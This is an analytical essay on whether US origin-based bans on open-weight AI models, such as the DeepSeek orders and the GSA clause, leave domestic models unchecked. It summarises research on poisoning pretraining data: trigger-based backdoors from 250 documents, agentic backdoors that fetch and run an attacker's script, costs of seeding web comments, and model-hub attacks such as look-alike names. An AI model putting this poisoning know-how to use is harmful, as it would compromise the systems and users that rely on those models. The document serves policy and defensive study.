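# Whether screening open AI models by country of origin gives false assurance about domestic ones

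## What does an origin rule check?

An origin rule is a law, contract term or company policy that allows or bars an AI model based on the country of its developer or owner. By the end of 2026, the United States had several such rules, aimed mainly at Chinese models, and two House committee chairmen were asking for more.

The models in dispute are mostly open-weight models, which means that anyone can download their trained parameters (the "weights", billions of numbers that training adjusts) and run them on their own machines. Fully open models, whose developers also publish the architecture, code and training data, are much rarer. American firms use Chinese open-weight models heavily, largely because they are cheap. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites figures from OpenRouter, a US service that routes requests to many models: in August 2026, 60 per cent of American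 token requests there went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.) The true share may be higher, since OpenRouter doesn't record use by companies that run models on their own servers.

Much of the security worry concerns backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour that someone hides in a model and that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. For example, a coding assistant might insert a flaw whenever a certain customer's name appears in a file, and write sound code otherwise. Testers who don't know the trigger see an ordinary model, and reading the weights doesn't help them much because no single number looks like an instruction. There are other dangers, since the files that come with the weights can carry ordinary malicious code, and a model can be consistently biased without any trigger. But backdoors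 are the main reason to check the developer's nationality, because a buyer who can't tell whether a model contains one can still find out who made it.

### Where a model can change

A model goes through several hands before it answers anyone's question, and each stage gives different people a chance to alter it.

| Stage | What happens | Who can alter the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The developer gathers text, code and images, much of it from the open web | Anyone who can publish or edit pages that end up in the collection; data suppliers; the developer's staff |
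| Training | The developer's computers set the weights from the data | Staff and contractors; intruders in the training systems; a government that can compel the developer |
| Release | The developer uploads the weights and accompanying files to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face | Staff with publishing rights; anyone who steals their credentials |
| Copying | Other people publish re-uploads, often compressed or in a new file format | Whoever makes the copy |
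| Fine-tuning | Someone trains the model further on new data and so makes a new model, a fine-tune | Whoever does the training; whoever supplies the new data |
| Deployment | A company or agency connects the model to its own software and records | The operator's staff; the hosting company; suppliers of the surrounding software |

People can copy and fine-tune a model many times, in any order. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China said this makes a model harder to remove than a radio on a cell tower, because people can download it once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products that don't disclose where it came from.

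The developer's nationality is most relevant to the training and release stages, where a government might pressure the company. A model from any country can be affected by a poisoned web page or copied and tampered with.

### Section 1532 and the DeepSeek order

In the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (text from AGORA), Congress gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days from enactment to order "covered artificial intelligence" off the department's systems, and gave contractors the same 30 days to stop using it on defence contracts. An official needs a company name and an ownership chart to apply this definition, which covers any AI from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek or from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. It also covers AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20 per cent.

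Congress also told the secretary to consider wider guidance against "covered artificial intelligence companies". These are companies that appear on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List or the Pentagon's list of firms with ties to the Chinese military, are domiciled in a "covered nation" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), or are under such a nation's unmitigated ownership, control or influence. The secretary must also find that the AI poses a risk to national security before excluding it. The section includes no test of a model's files, training data or behaviour, and it doesn't cover an American-owned developer that appears on neither list. It requires the secretary to take steps to reduce risk only when granting a waiver for a DeepSeek model, for research or a mission-critical task.

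The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended the DeepSeek ban to civilian agencies with Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01. The order appeared in the Federal Register on 20 October 2026, months after it took effect, but accounts differ on the earlier date. The law firm Wiley's client alert on Legal 500, *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), gives 24 July as the date the order was issued and took effect, and ExecutiveGov (2026) gives the same date. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Secretary Markwayne Mullin's letter to 26 June. Reuters also described a July memo, so the June date is probably an error or belongs to an earlier document.

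Civilian agencies must keep DeepSeek and its affiliates out of every purchasing channel. They must also remove from their systems the company's products and third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Contractors whose contracts include the relevant clause must make a reasonable inquiry into what they and their subcontractors use, and report anything they find within three business days. The Department of War (the Defense Department's current name) and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders, which cover third-party products more narrowly and give no reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

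The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the statute behind all three orders, does not test for country of origin. A council of agencies identifies a supply-chain risk in a particular vendor and recommends action, and the official responsible for each part of government decides whether to exclude that vendor. The first published order, in September 2025, targeted a Swiss cybersecurity company, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025). In July 2026, Mayer Brown (2026) described the Department of War using the same act, along with a separate procurement power, against Anthropic, an American developer. The United States therefore has a law that can be applied to a domestic model, but it works on one named company at a time and only after an official has decided that there is a risk.

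### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, spent most of 2026 rewriting a standard contract clause for AI. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to use only "American AI Systems", defined as systems "developed and produced in the United States". It also prohibited foreign AI, including "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". Read literally, the draft would have excluded an American product with a single AI component from a laboratory in Toronto or Paris.

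Industry objected, and the version of 17 June dropped the ban. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, contractors would instead have to "maximize" their use of language models that US-incorporated entities develop, manage and operate. The test had moved from where the system was built to where the company was incorporated. The Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the shift toward "risk-based foreign-ownership screening" but called the flow-down duties for open-weight developers unworkable (PSC, 2026). Flow-down duties oblige a contractor to impose the same terms on its suppliers, but a developer that posts weights for anyone to download has no contract with most of the people who use them.

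GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, effective 19 October. It is a "class deviation", which works as policy until GSA rescinds it or writes a formal regulation. According to Mondaq (2026), the clause applies only when the government is buying a system in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. MeriTalk reports two origin requirements for contractors. They must maximise the use of systems that are developed, managed and operated in the United States, with protection against foreign-government control or compelled disclosure of data. They must also disclose, after due diligence, whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements.

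This is a preference with a disclosure duty, and it relies heavily on what suppliers say. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a contractor may use its subcontractors' own attestations and existing audit papers to show diligence on how they handle government data, and may have to rely on the model's provider to learn of any foreign-government modification.

Prime contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control terms down to fully open models, but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models released without data and code, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Outsiders can inspect more of a fully open model, but the exception doesn't require that anyone has done so.

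The clause also lets the government run automated assessments of any model under it, American or foreign, for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend the model at any time. But the clause doesn't require the government to do either, and benchmark questions are unlikely to contain a trigger that their writers don't know about.

### What the House chairmen want

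On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that build on Chinese models. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor. Their 12 recommendations would extend origin rules well beyond DeepSeek. According to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairmen want to ban Chinese-developed models from all federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them.

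Other items on the list have more to do with knowing what a model is made of. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, mentions a standard for where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" (an inventory of the models and other parts inside a product) and an American open-weight initiative to compete on price. An inventory would be useful for models from any country. The chairmen also call for systematic evaluation, which Smalley describes as evaluation of Chinese models.

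### Three kinds of reason

Officials have given many reasons for these rules, most of which have little to do with model weights. The DHS order is the best example because its reasons are public.

Most of the objections concern DeepSeek's hosted service, the website and programming interface that the company runs. DHS pointed out that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, where the law gives the state broad access to what private companies hold. The company collects personal information when users open accounts and may track their devices, and a federal employee's prompts could end up as intelligence material. These are serious objections to using DeepSeek's website for government business, but they don't apply when an agency downloads the weights and runs them on a server in Virginia, because the prompts go to that server instead of to DeepSeek. CyberScoop also noted that some of the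 privacy concerns could apply equally to American models.

As another reason, DHS cited research that had found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* attributes the research to the security firm NowSecure. The app is conventional software with conventional bugs, and downloading a model doesn't install it.

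The remaining concern is the weights. DHS wrote that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", as quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. Only this claim would justify removing a DeepSeek model from a machine with no connection to China, and the support for it is thin. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that DHS cited the research on the iPhone app as evidence. DHS also warned that the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. That warning does concern the weights, and an agency can check it by testing the model, as it could with any other.

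The chairmen's case has a similar gap. When they announced the investigation in April 2026, Moolenaar said that the models Airbnb and Anysphere used "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. The November report makes the more careful claim that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and says that hard-to-detect risks presumably exist in any AI system, whatever its origin. He has a point, but there may be evidence that isn't public, since the committees received classified briefings and their report has a classified annex. A shortage of public evidence also doesn't show that the weights are clean, because backdoors are hard to detect.

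### What an American model has to pass

Suppose a contractor offers a civilian agency a model that a US-owned company trained in the United States. Section 1532 doesn't apply. The DeepSeek order applies only if the product contains DeepSeek's technology. That depends on the model's lineage (the chain of models and data from which it descends), which the contractor may not know. Under the GSA clause, the model counts toward the American share that contractors must maximise.

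Nobody in this process has to check which web pages went into the training data or who could have edited them. At the training stage, the GSA clause calls for the company to disclose changes made for a foreign government. That doesn't cover changes made by an employee with a grudge or an intruder working for a criminal group. In practice it also misses changes made by a foreign agent on the payroll, because the company can't disclose what it doesn't know. None of the legal or press accounts of the final clause mentions a duty to confirm, after release and copying, that the file the agency loads is the one the developer published. It is also unclear whose nationality counts when an American company fine-tunes a Chinese model.

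The GSA clause does set requirements for deployment, and they apply to every model it covers. Contractors must provide means of human oversight, keep an audit trail of the steps the system records, segregate government data, and report security incidents within 72 hours of discovery. These requirements would limit the damage from a compromised American model and might reveal the compromise, but only after the model is in use.

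The DHS order contains its own example of checking that depends on origin. Until agencies have removed DeepSeek, DHS encourages them to watch traffic in and out of their networks, log more, tighten controls on data leaving the system and flag anomalies. All of those measures would help against a misbehaving model from any country. The order recommends them for the period before full removal and doesn't mention the replacement. (Agencies have other security obligations, so the monitoring need not stop. But nothing in this order would keep it going.)

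### The false-assurance argument

A model passes an origin test when its developer has an acceptable nationality. This is evidence about one threat, that a hostile government had the model built or altered to work against its users. It provides almost no evidence about a poisoned web page, a tampered re-upload, a rogue employee or a bad fine-tune. That gap alone is no reason to drop origin rules, because nearly every security measure is incomplete.

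The stronger argument is that buyers will take a model that clears an official screen as cleared in general, and will then test it less, monitor it less and connect it to more sensitive systems than a model without the label. The way politicians talk encourages this reading. Garbarino's statement at the launch of the investigation referred to "trusted American alternatives", as though being American made a model trustworthy. But one phrase in a press release doesn't show that any buyer has become less careful. A little evidence points the other way, since DoorDash told the committees that it treats "model inputs, outputs, and proposed actions as untrusted" and validates model files. However, DoorDash was answering investigators' questions about Chinese models, so its answer doesn't show how much care a firm takes with an American one.

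Some simple algebra shows what the argument needs. Let *f* be the probability that a foreign model carries a compromise its own government arranged, and *o* the probability of a compromise by any other route. Assume that *o* is the same for foreign and domestic models, that the domestic government poses no threat, and that both numbers are small enough to add. If a user's checks catch a share *d* of compromised models, someone using the foreign model faces an undetected compromise with probability of roughly (*f* + *o*)(1 − *d*). An origin rule moves that user to a domestic model and so removes *f*. If the label also lowers the share that checks catch, from *d* to *d′*, the probability becomes *o*(1 − *d′*). The rule has made the user less safe when

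*o*(1 − *d′*) > (*f* + *o*)(1 − *d*).

As a made-up example, suppose checks catch 60 per cent of compromised models before the rule takes effect. If *f* is a quarter of *o*, the rule backfires once the label lowers the share caught below 50 per cent. If *f* equals *o*, the share has to fall below 20 per cent. If *f* is at least one and a half times *o*, the rule can't backfire, even if users stop checking completely.

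So the argument requires the other routes to be a large part of the total risk, and the loss of scrutiny to be real and fairly big. It can hold even if American models are no worse than Chinese ones and the Chinese threat is real. The inequality also counts all compromises equally, regardless of how much harm each one does. A government that plants a backdoor on purpose may do far more harm with it than a vandal whose poisoned page happened to land in a training set, and anyone who believes that should give *f* extra weight.

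## Can outsiders poison a model through the open web?

Most large language models learn from overlapping collections of public web pages, wherever their developers are based. The largest common source is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion pages that grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Developers filter this archive before training on it, and some publish the filtered version. Two of these public training sets, FineWeb and DCLM, come entirely from Common Crawl, and a third, Dolma 3, takes 97 per cent of its documents from there, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026).

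Anyone in any country can add to this archive without permission by publishing a page, or commenting on someone else's, and waiting for the crawler to collect it. Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves, and on the open web that material can reach every developer who collects the page.

Web training sets already contain material from foreign governments. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a dataset of 118 million articles from state media in 136 countries, all extracted from the FineWeb collections after FineWeb's own filtering. The articles are ordinary news, not attacks. But an American company that trains on FineWeb is also training on any articles from Chinese, Russian and Iranian state outlets that passed the filters.

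It's harder to say how much training data a particular American model shares with a particular Chinese one. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide for themselves what to reveal about their training data. It's reasonable to infer some overlap because so many developers use Common Crawl, but outsiders can't measure it.

### The 250-document study

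Until late 2025, researchers mostly assumed that a poisoner had to control some percentage of the training data, often 0.1 per cent. That was reassuring, because 0.1 per cent of a very large training set is an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, whatever the size of the training set. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, and ran the largest experiments of their kind at the time.

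They trained models of four sizes from scratch: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

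The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared in the input and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

To measure success, the team gave each model 300 text excerpts it hadn't trained on, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a run of text is. If the model assigns probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens in a passage, the perplexity is

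exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is, on average, as unpredictable as if each token were picked from 50 equally likely options.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model had by then trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this didn't protect it. If anything, the smallest model was the least affected. In the charts Anthropic published with the study, its perplexity rose by about 240 in the 250-document runs, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models.

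### From a fixed count to a vanishing share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For a model with *P* parameters trained on 20*P* tokens, the poisoned share is

420,000 / (20*P*),

which halves every time the model doubles in size. The table compares this with the older assumption, by working out how many documents of the same length would make up 0.1 per cent of the data.

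| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the data | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

The English part of FineWeb alone has more than 15 trillion tokens. If poisoning required a fixed percentage of the training data, an attacker would need about nine million documents to poison a model trained on all of it. If 250 documents were still enough, they would make up less than three parts in 100 million of the data. The experiments stopped at 260 billion tokens, so they did not test whether 250 would be enough at this scale.

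Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may explain why the extra clean text doesn't dilute the poison. Another plausible reason is that an invented trigger phrase appears nowhere else, so the clean text can't teach the model a different response to it.

Less targeted damage does seem to depend on the share of training data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed *C*ε^*a*, where *C* and *a* changed with the model's size and the length of training. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore has to supply more poison as the training set grows, though one planting a narrow backdoor may not.

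The 250-document team checked their result with a different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training with between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the data poisoned. Again the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on, and hardly at all on the percentage. The attack needed more poisoned examples overall when many appeared in the same training step, perhaps because the model has to update its weights a certain number of times to learn the behaviour.

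They found much the same in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The planted behaviour was more worrying in this case, because Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, learned to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. The curve the researchers fitted to these results suggests that an attacker would need only three or four more poisoned examples for a hundredfold increase in clean data, although they warn that other curves could fit equally well. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service. The language switch needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

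Poisoning fine-tuning data requires different access, however. Companies usually assemble this data privately, often with outside contractors' help, so a stranger with a website can't count on reaching it. Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical this route is.

### Gibberish, small models and later training

A model that produces gibberish when someone types a strange phrase is a nuisance, and its operator would soon notice. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic says it's unclear whether the same pattern holds for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the result makes poisoning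 through the data pipeline more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

Thirteen billion parameters is also small by 2026 standards. The constant count was observed over a 20-fold range of model sizes, and the leading models are well above that range.

The more serious gap is what happens to a backdoor after pretraining. Before release, developers train the model further with supervised fine-tuning, where it imitates good answers, and usually with preference training or reinforcement learning, where it learns from comparisons or scores. If these stages remove the backdoor, it never reaches users.

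Souly and colleagues tested on a small scale whether backdoors survive further training, and theirs mostly faded. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor. They then used "simulated alignment" to teach the models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples brought the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30 per cent, and similar training brought it almost to zero in Pythia. This test favoured the defender, because the training targeted the planted behaviour directly and a real developer wouldn't know what to target. But untargeted training also almost eliminated the Llama backdoor, after 100,000 harmless fine-tuning examples. The researchers say they did not demonstrate an attack that persists through realistic post-training.

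Other experiments have had mixed results on how much of a backdoor survives later training. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which pretraining backdoors that made a model produce gibberish persisted, while those that switched off its refusals mostly didn't. In another 2024 study they cite, backdoors lasted better in larger models, but these were planted during fine-tuning rather than pretraining. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time after fine-tuning stopped working after clean preference training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that a backdoor weakened greatly during supervised fine-tuning but partly survived even reinforcement learning.

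### A harmful backdoor that survived

The most important follow-up appeared in October 2026. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful behaviour through pretraining data alone and carried it through a full, clean post-training process. (The work isn't an independent replication. Most of the team were at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both studies.)

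They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with poison making up 0.1 per cent. Then they turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by typing commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change that script at any time without altering the model again.

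The team compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear on that company's machines without the attacker placing it there. They also tried writing the poison in two ways, as sample conversations showing the bad behaviour and as ordinary technical prose stating the rule. The prose worked far better, and it contains much less for a filter to detect.

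The table shows how often the attack with prose poison succeeded after all post-training. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any attempt produced the malicious command.

| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. They scored about as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests, so a buyer comparing benchmark results would have had no warning.

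This answers the objection that poisoning from the web can only produce gibberish, but it doesn't show that 250 documents can produce something worse. The full dose of poison, 0.1 per cent of the training data, came to about half a million documents. When the team cut it to 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command on only 1.4 per cent of triggered requests, compared with 20 per cent for a run at the full dose. The 2,500 short documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment, so a similar volume of text had a much weaker effect. The low-dose test used a single run and the weaker, rare-string trigger, and nobody knows yet how the file-path trigger would perform at that dose. Hu and colleagues also trained every model size on the same 100 billion tokens, so their results can't separate the effect of the number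 of poisoned documents from the effect of their percentage.

The attack got stronger with each increase in model size, which is worrying because real models are much bigger. But size had the opposite effect in another 2026 experiment. Graf and colleagues planted a brand preference, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. At a dose of 0.1 per cent, the poison shifted the largest model's preference by 19 percentage points before clean fine-tuning and by only 2.6 points afterward. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. Both results can be right, because a general lean toward one brand differs from a triggered command, but it's too early to say that bigger models always retain poison better.

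None of these follow-ups answers the original question for frontier-scale models. Hu's team and Graf's team both used models smaller than the largest one Souly and colleagues had tested a year earlier, which had 13 billion parameters.

### Getting the documents in

All these experiments start with the poison already in the training set. Anthropic argues that getting it there is a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents needed, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single page could make that page longer.

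The classic work on this is by Carlini and co-authors, who argued in 2023 that poisoning web-scale datasets was practical. Some datasets, including the image collection LAION-400M, were lists of web addresses, not the content itself, so anyone who bought an expired address on the list could change what later users downloaded. An attacker could have poisoned 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M this way for about $60, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). Carlini's team also estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, which Souly and colleagues translate into about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, an earlier version of the training set mentioned above.

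Graf and colleagues asked a harder question: what happens to planted text on ordinary websites once crawlers and filters have dealt with it? They looked at public comment sections. In a sample of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release, 3.4 per cent had comments. The team replaced those comments, in their own copy of the data, with short question-and-answer pairs, and ran the pages through the tools that produced Dolma 3. The software that extracts text from web pages kept the comment 71.9 per cent of the time. Of those pages, 28.8 per cent passed the basic rules on things like length and repetition, 40.4 per cent of the remainder passed the language filter, and 47.1 per cent of what was left passed the quality filter. Multiplying the three gives 5.5 per cent. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set is then

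0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13 per cent. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final set would have to try about 190,000, which is within reach of automated commenting software. Most of those attempts would fail simply because the page has no comment section.

Even combined with the 250-document result, this figure doesn't show that the attack would be easy. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the other study were around 30 times as long, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments can install a backdoor. If planting succeeded at the same rate, inserting the half a million documents behind Hu and colleagues' strongest results would require attempts on nearly 400 million pages. Whether poison survives also depends on its kind, because some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf's team tried this,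 the rewriting removed gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of planted factual claims meaningfully intact.

The estimate may be too high because Graf's team posted nothing on live websites, where spam protection would stop some comments. They also tested only one set of filters, and the big laboratories' private ones may be stricter. But the estimate may be too low because an attacker can own websites as well as comment on other people's, and can write text designed to pass the filters. Dolma's filters are public, so anyone can test text against them in advance. Fully open models, which the GSA clause treats more leniently, have this weakness because publishing their data and code lets a poisoner see what will get through.

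Filters of this kind look for spam, foreign languages and bad writing, so they miss well-written lies. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers also removed websites under EU sanctions, including a large Russian propaganda network, from their training data. They knew of no earlier developer who had filtered for propaganda this way.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known real attempt to influence Western chatbots by filling the web with text. The French government agency Viginum identified it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. By early 2025 it had about 150 sites, which mostly republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, as The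 Decoder noted. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that the intended readers were probably machines. People now call the tactic "LLM grooming".

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 with 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 34 per cent of their 450 answers, declined to answer in 18 per cent and debunked it in 48 per cent, according to Riddle. Fifty-six of the answers linked to Pravda sites. NewsGuard tested the chatbots again in January 2026 with five false claims, and they repeated them half the time. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* reports that by then the network had 370 sites and had published about six million articles in a year.

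Other researchers have found much less. According to UTS (2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* put 13 prompts about Kremlin claims to four chatbots, and only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, while 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR asked 30 questions, and the answers cited the network twice. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a joint test with NewsGuard that also had milder results. Chatbots were tested on 30 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran and debunked them about three-quarters of the time.

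Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard's audits of the network start from falsehoods that it is known to push, and some of these are too obscure for reputable outlets to have covered. Researchers call such topics data voids, meaning that searches for them return few results from legitimate sources (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). Language matters for the same reason. When journalists asked Microsoft's Copilot whether a Dane had died in an attack on a Ukrainian flying school, it correctly called the story false in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovene. The figures of 34 and 50 per cent measure how chatbots handle the hardest cases, not the share of all answers that Russia has corrupted.

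NewsGuard's findings also don't show that the articles changed any model's weights. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presents them as evidence of this, but many chatbots search the web while they answer, and a link to a Pravda page suggests that the chatbot found the page by searching. The think tank Demos studied this search route in 2026, using claims from a different Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. About one in six of the 3,000 answers it collected supported or amplified the claims, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). An agency that runs a downloaded model without web search isn't exposed to this problem, though the model could still have absorbed the articles in training.

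Even if the articles did get into the weights, the result wouldn't be a backdoor, because a chatbot that has learned a false story about Ukraine will repeat it without a trigger to anyone who asks, including a tester. The number of documents needed also differs, because an invented trigger has no competition in the training data, while a false claim about a well-covered war has to compete with everything else on the subject. Press coverage sometimes confuses planting false claims with planting backdoors. Volný's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, for example, presents the 250-document study as proof that 250 documents are enough to get a piece of information into a model, which the researchers didn't test.

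The developer's country can be a useful clue to overt bias of this sort. The same Czech article reports that Alice, the assistant from the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86 per cent of its answers in Russian. A rule that excluded Alice because of its origin would remove a real problem, though a buyer could also find that problem by asking Alice a few questions.

The Pravda network matters more as evidence of how poisoned text could reach a model. A pro-Russian operation can publish millions of pages a year for crawlers to collect, and Hu and colleagues got their 92.7 per cent result with half a million short poisoned documents. No public evidence suggests that the network has tried to plant a backdoor, and no one has measured how many of its pages survive a major laboratory's filters. But a government could try to plant one this way without any influence over an AI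 company. In the previous section's algebra, such an attack belongs under *o*, the risk that remains after a user switches to a domestic model, even when the attacker is the foreign state that the origin rule was meant to keep out.

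## What can be altered between the developer and the download?

Poisoned text gets into a model before its release. Someone can also alter or replace a sound model after its release, before the user downloads it.

Few users download models directly from the developer's servers. Most get them from a hub, usually Hugging Face, or from a cloud company's catalogue, which may itself draw on Hugging Face. Their software requests a model by account name and model name, then loads whatever files it receives. An origin rule is applied to the company that the name suggests, but it doesn't establish that the files came from that company.

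An attacker can exploit this in four ways.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike name | A free account with a name close to the developer's | A convincing page under a slightly wrong name |
| Abandoned account name | A name that its owner has deleted from the hub | The correct name, often in code that has worked for years |
| Altered copy | A free account and a copy of the real model | A smaller or more convenient version from a third party |
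| Breach of the hub | Access to the hub's systems or to the developer's account | The developer's own page |

None of these requires any influence over the developer.

### Look-alike names

In the best-known early demonstration, in 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited a model from the American research group EleutherAI so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Mithril then uploaded the edited model under the account name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. The point was that the model, which Mithril called PoisonGPT, still performed normally on other subjects. The model is not known to have caused any harm.

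In 2024, Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* warned of the same tactic, "namesquatting", on Hugging Face. Criminals had already used it to spread malware through the public repositories where programmers download Python and JavaScript code.

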